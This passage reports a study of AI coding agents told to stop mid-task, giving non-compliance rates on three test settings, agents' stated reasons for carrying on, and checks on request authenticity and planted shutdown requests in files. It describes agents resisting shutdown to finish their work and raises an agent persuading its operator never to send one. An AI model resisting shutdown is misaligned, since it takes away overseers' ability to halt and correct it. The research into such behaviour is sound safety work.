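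In all three settings, models complied most often when the message said that the team behind the task had cancelled it and would not use the work. Cancelling a task differs from guaranteeing that it gets done, but either change can distinguish the same two robots. If coffee becomes worthless, the first coffee robot leaves its switch alone, because that is worth 0 and disabling the switch is worth −1. The second robot gets 5 from running, so it still disables the switch, which is worth 4, compared with 3 for leaving it alone. The low rate of resistance after a cancellation therefore favours the view that models stay on as a means to completing the task. The cancellation was also the only one of the six messages that didn't order the agent to stop, so the clarity of the order doesn't explain why it worked best.

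However, the difference was sometimes tiny. On SWE-chat, non-compliance was 0.3 per cent after a cancellation and 0.4 per cent after a human overseer called for an emergency halt, which did not make the task any less worthwhile. A plain request to stop had the highest rate there, at 2.7 per cent. The source of the request and the reason for it seem to matter about as much as whether the task is still worth doing.

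Another AI model sorted the explanations that agents gave for not complying.

| Stated reason | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request looks suspicious | 7.8% | 38.6% | 20.7% |
| The task comes first | 12.0% | 22.0% | 25.8% |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| Agrees to stop, but selects "postpone" | 1.8% | 0.0% | 18.5% |
| Treats the request as a deadline | 4.2% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
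| No reason given | 52.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% |
| Other | 7.8% | 9.3% | 17.1% |

In each setting, between a quarter and a third of the non-compliant responses put the task first or expressed a wish to finish it, as agents would if they were staying on as a means to completing the task. The responses in the fourth and fifth rows look like simple confusion. After a warning that it had nearly used up its budget and had to stop, Moonshot's Kimi K3 wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. No row is specifically for wanting to stay on for its own sake, though "other" could include such responses.

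Biyani and colleagues warn that these labels do not establish an agent's underlying motivation. An agent may give a reason that did not influence what it did, and on SWE-bench more than half gave no reason. The guarantee test is meant to avoid this problem, and the signature check partly serves as that test for suspicion. On SWE-chat, 60.8 per cent of the non-compliant responses came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine, so doubts about the request's source can't easily explain those responses. On Terminal-Bench the figure was only 11.4 per cent, and few of the agents that called a request suspicious had used the check.

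The timing of the shutdown request also gives evidence about whether agents resist shutdown as a means to finishing their work. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3 per cent when the request came near the start of a recording to 1.2 per cent near the end, where more agents claimed to be nearly finished. An agent that wanted to keep running for its own sake would have no special reason to resist just before its work was done. But on Terminal-Bench the rate peaked in the middle and then fell, and on SWE-chat it hardly changed, so the timing supports this interpretation only on SWE-bench.

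Before adding the signature check, the researchers sent the same requests as plain text, so the models could not confirm who had written them. Qwen's non-compliance on Terminal-Bench was 47.5 per cent in those runs, and Fable 5's was 23.0 per cent, against zero with the check. In about three quarters of the non-compliant responses, the model simply carried on with the task. This time the lowest rate was for the overseer's emergency halt rather than the cancelled task, which weakens the argument from cancellation.

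Agents that work with files and websites are supposed to ignore commands that strangers have hidden there, so these higher rates shouldn't be read as a stronger wish to stay on. When the researchers planted the overseer's request in files and query results that the agents read during their work, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Fable 5 in one and Qwen in none. Fable 5 ignored the planted requests out of the same caution that made it ignore a genuine one. The signature check let agents tell who had sent the request, as a coffee robot needs to tell its operator from a passing child. But the later runs also added instructions about how to stop and a reminder that the agent could check, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the signature check.

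ShutdownMod partly addresses the earlier worry that models may suspect they are being tested. Two AI judges rated the SWE-chat conversations about as likely to be tests as a sample of real use, with average scores of 0.79 and 0.81, while the benchmark recordings scored around 0.95 or higher. However, the tested models may have noticed signs of a test that the judges missed.

The tests cover only goals that the agents received in the conversation. They can't show whether an agent would resist shutdown to serve a goal it had picked up in training, and nobody would know which outcome to guarantee to test for that. The tests also begin when the shutdown request arrives, so they would miss an agent that had persuaded its operator never to send one.
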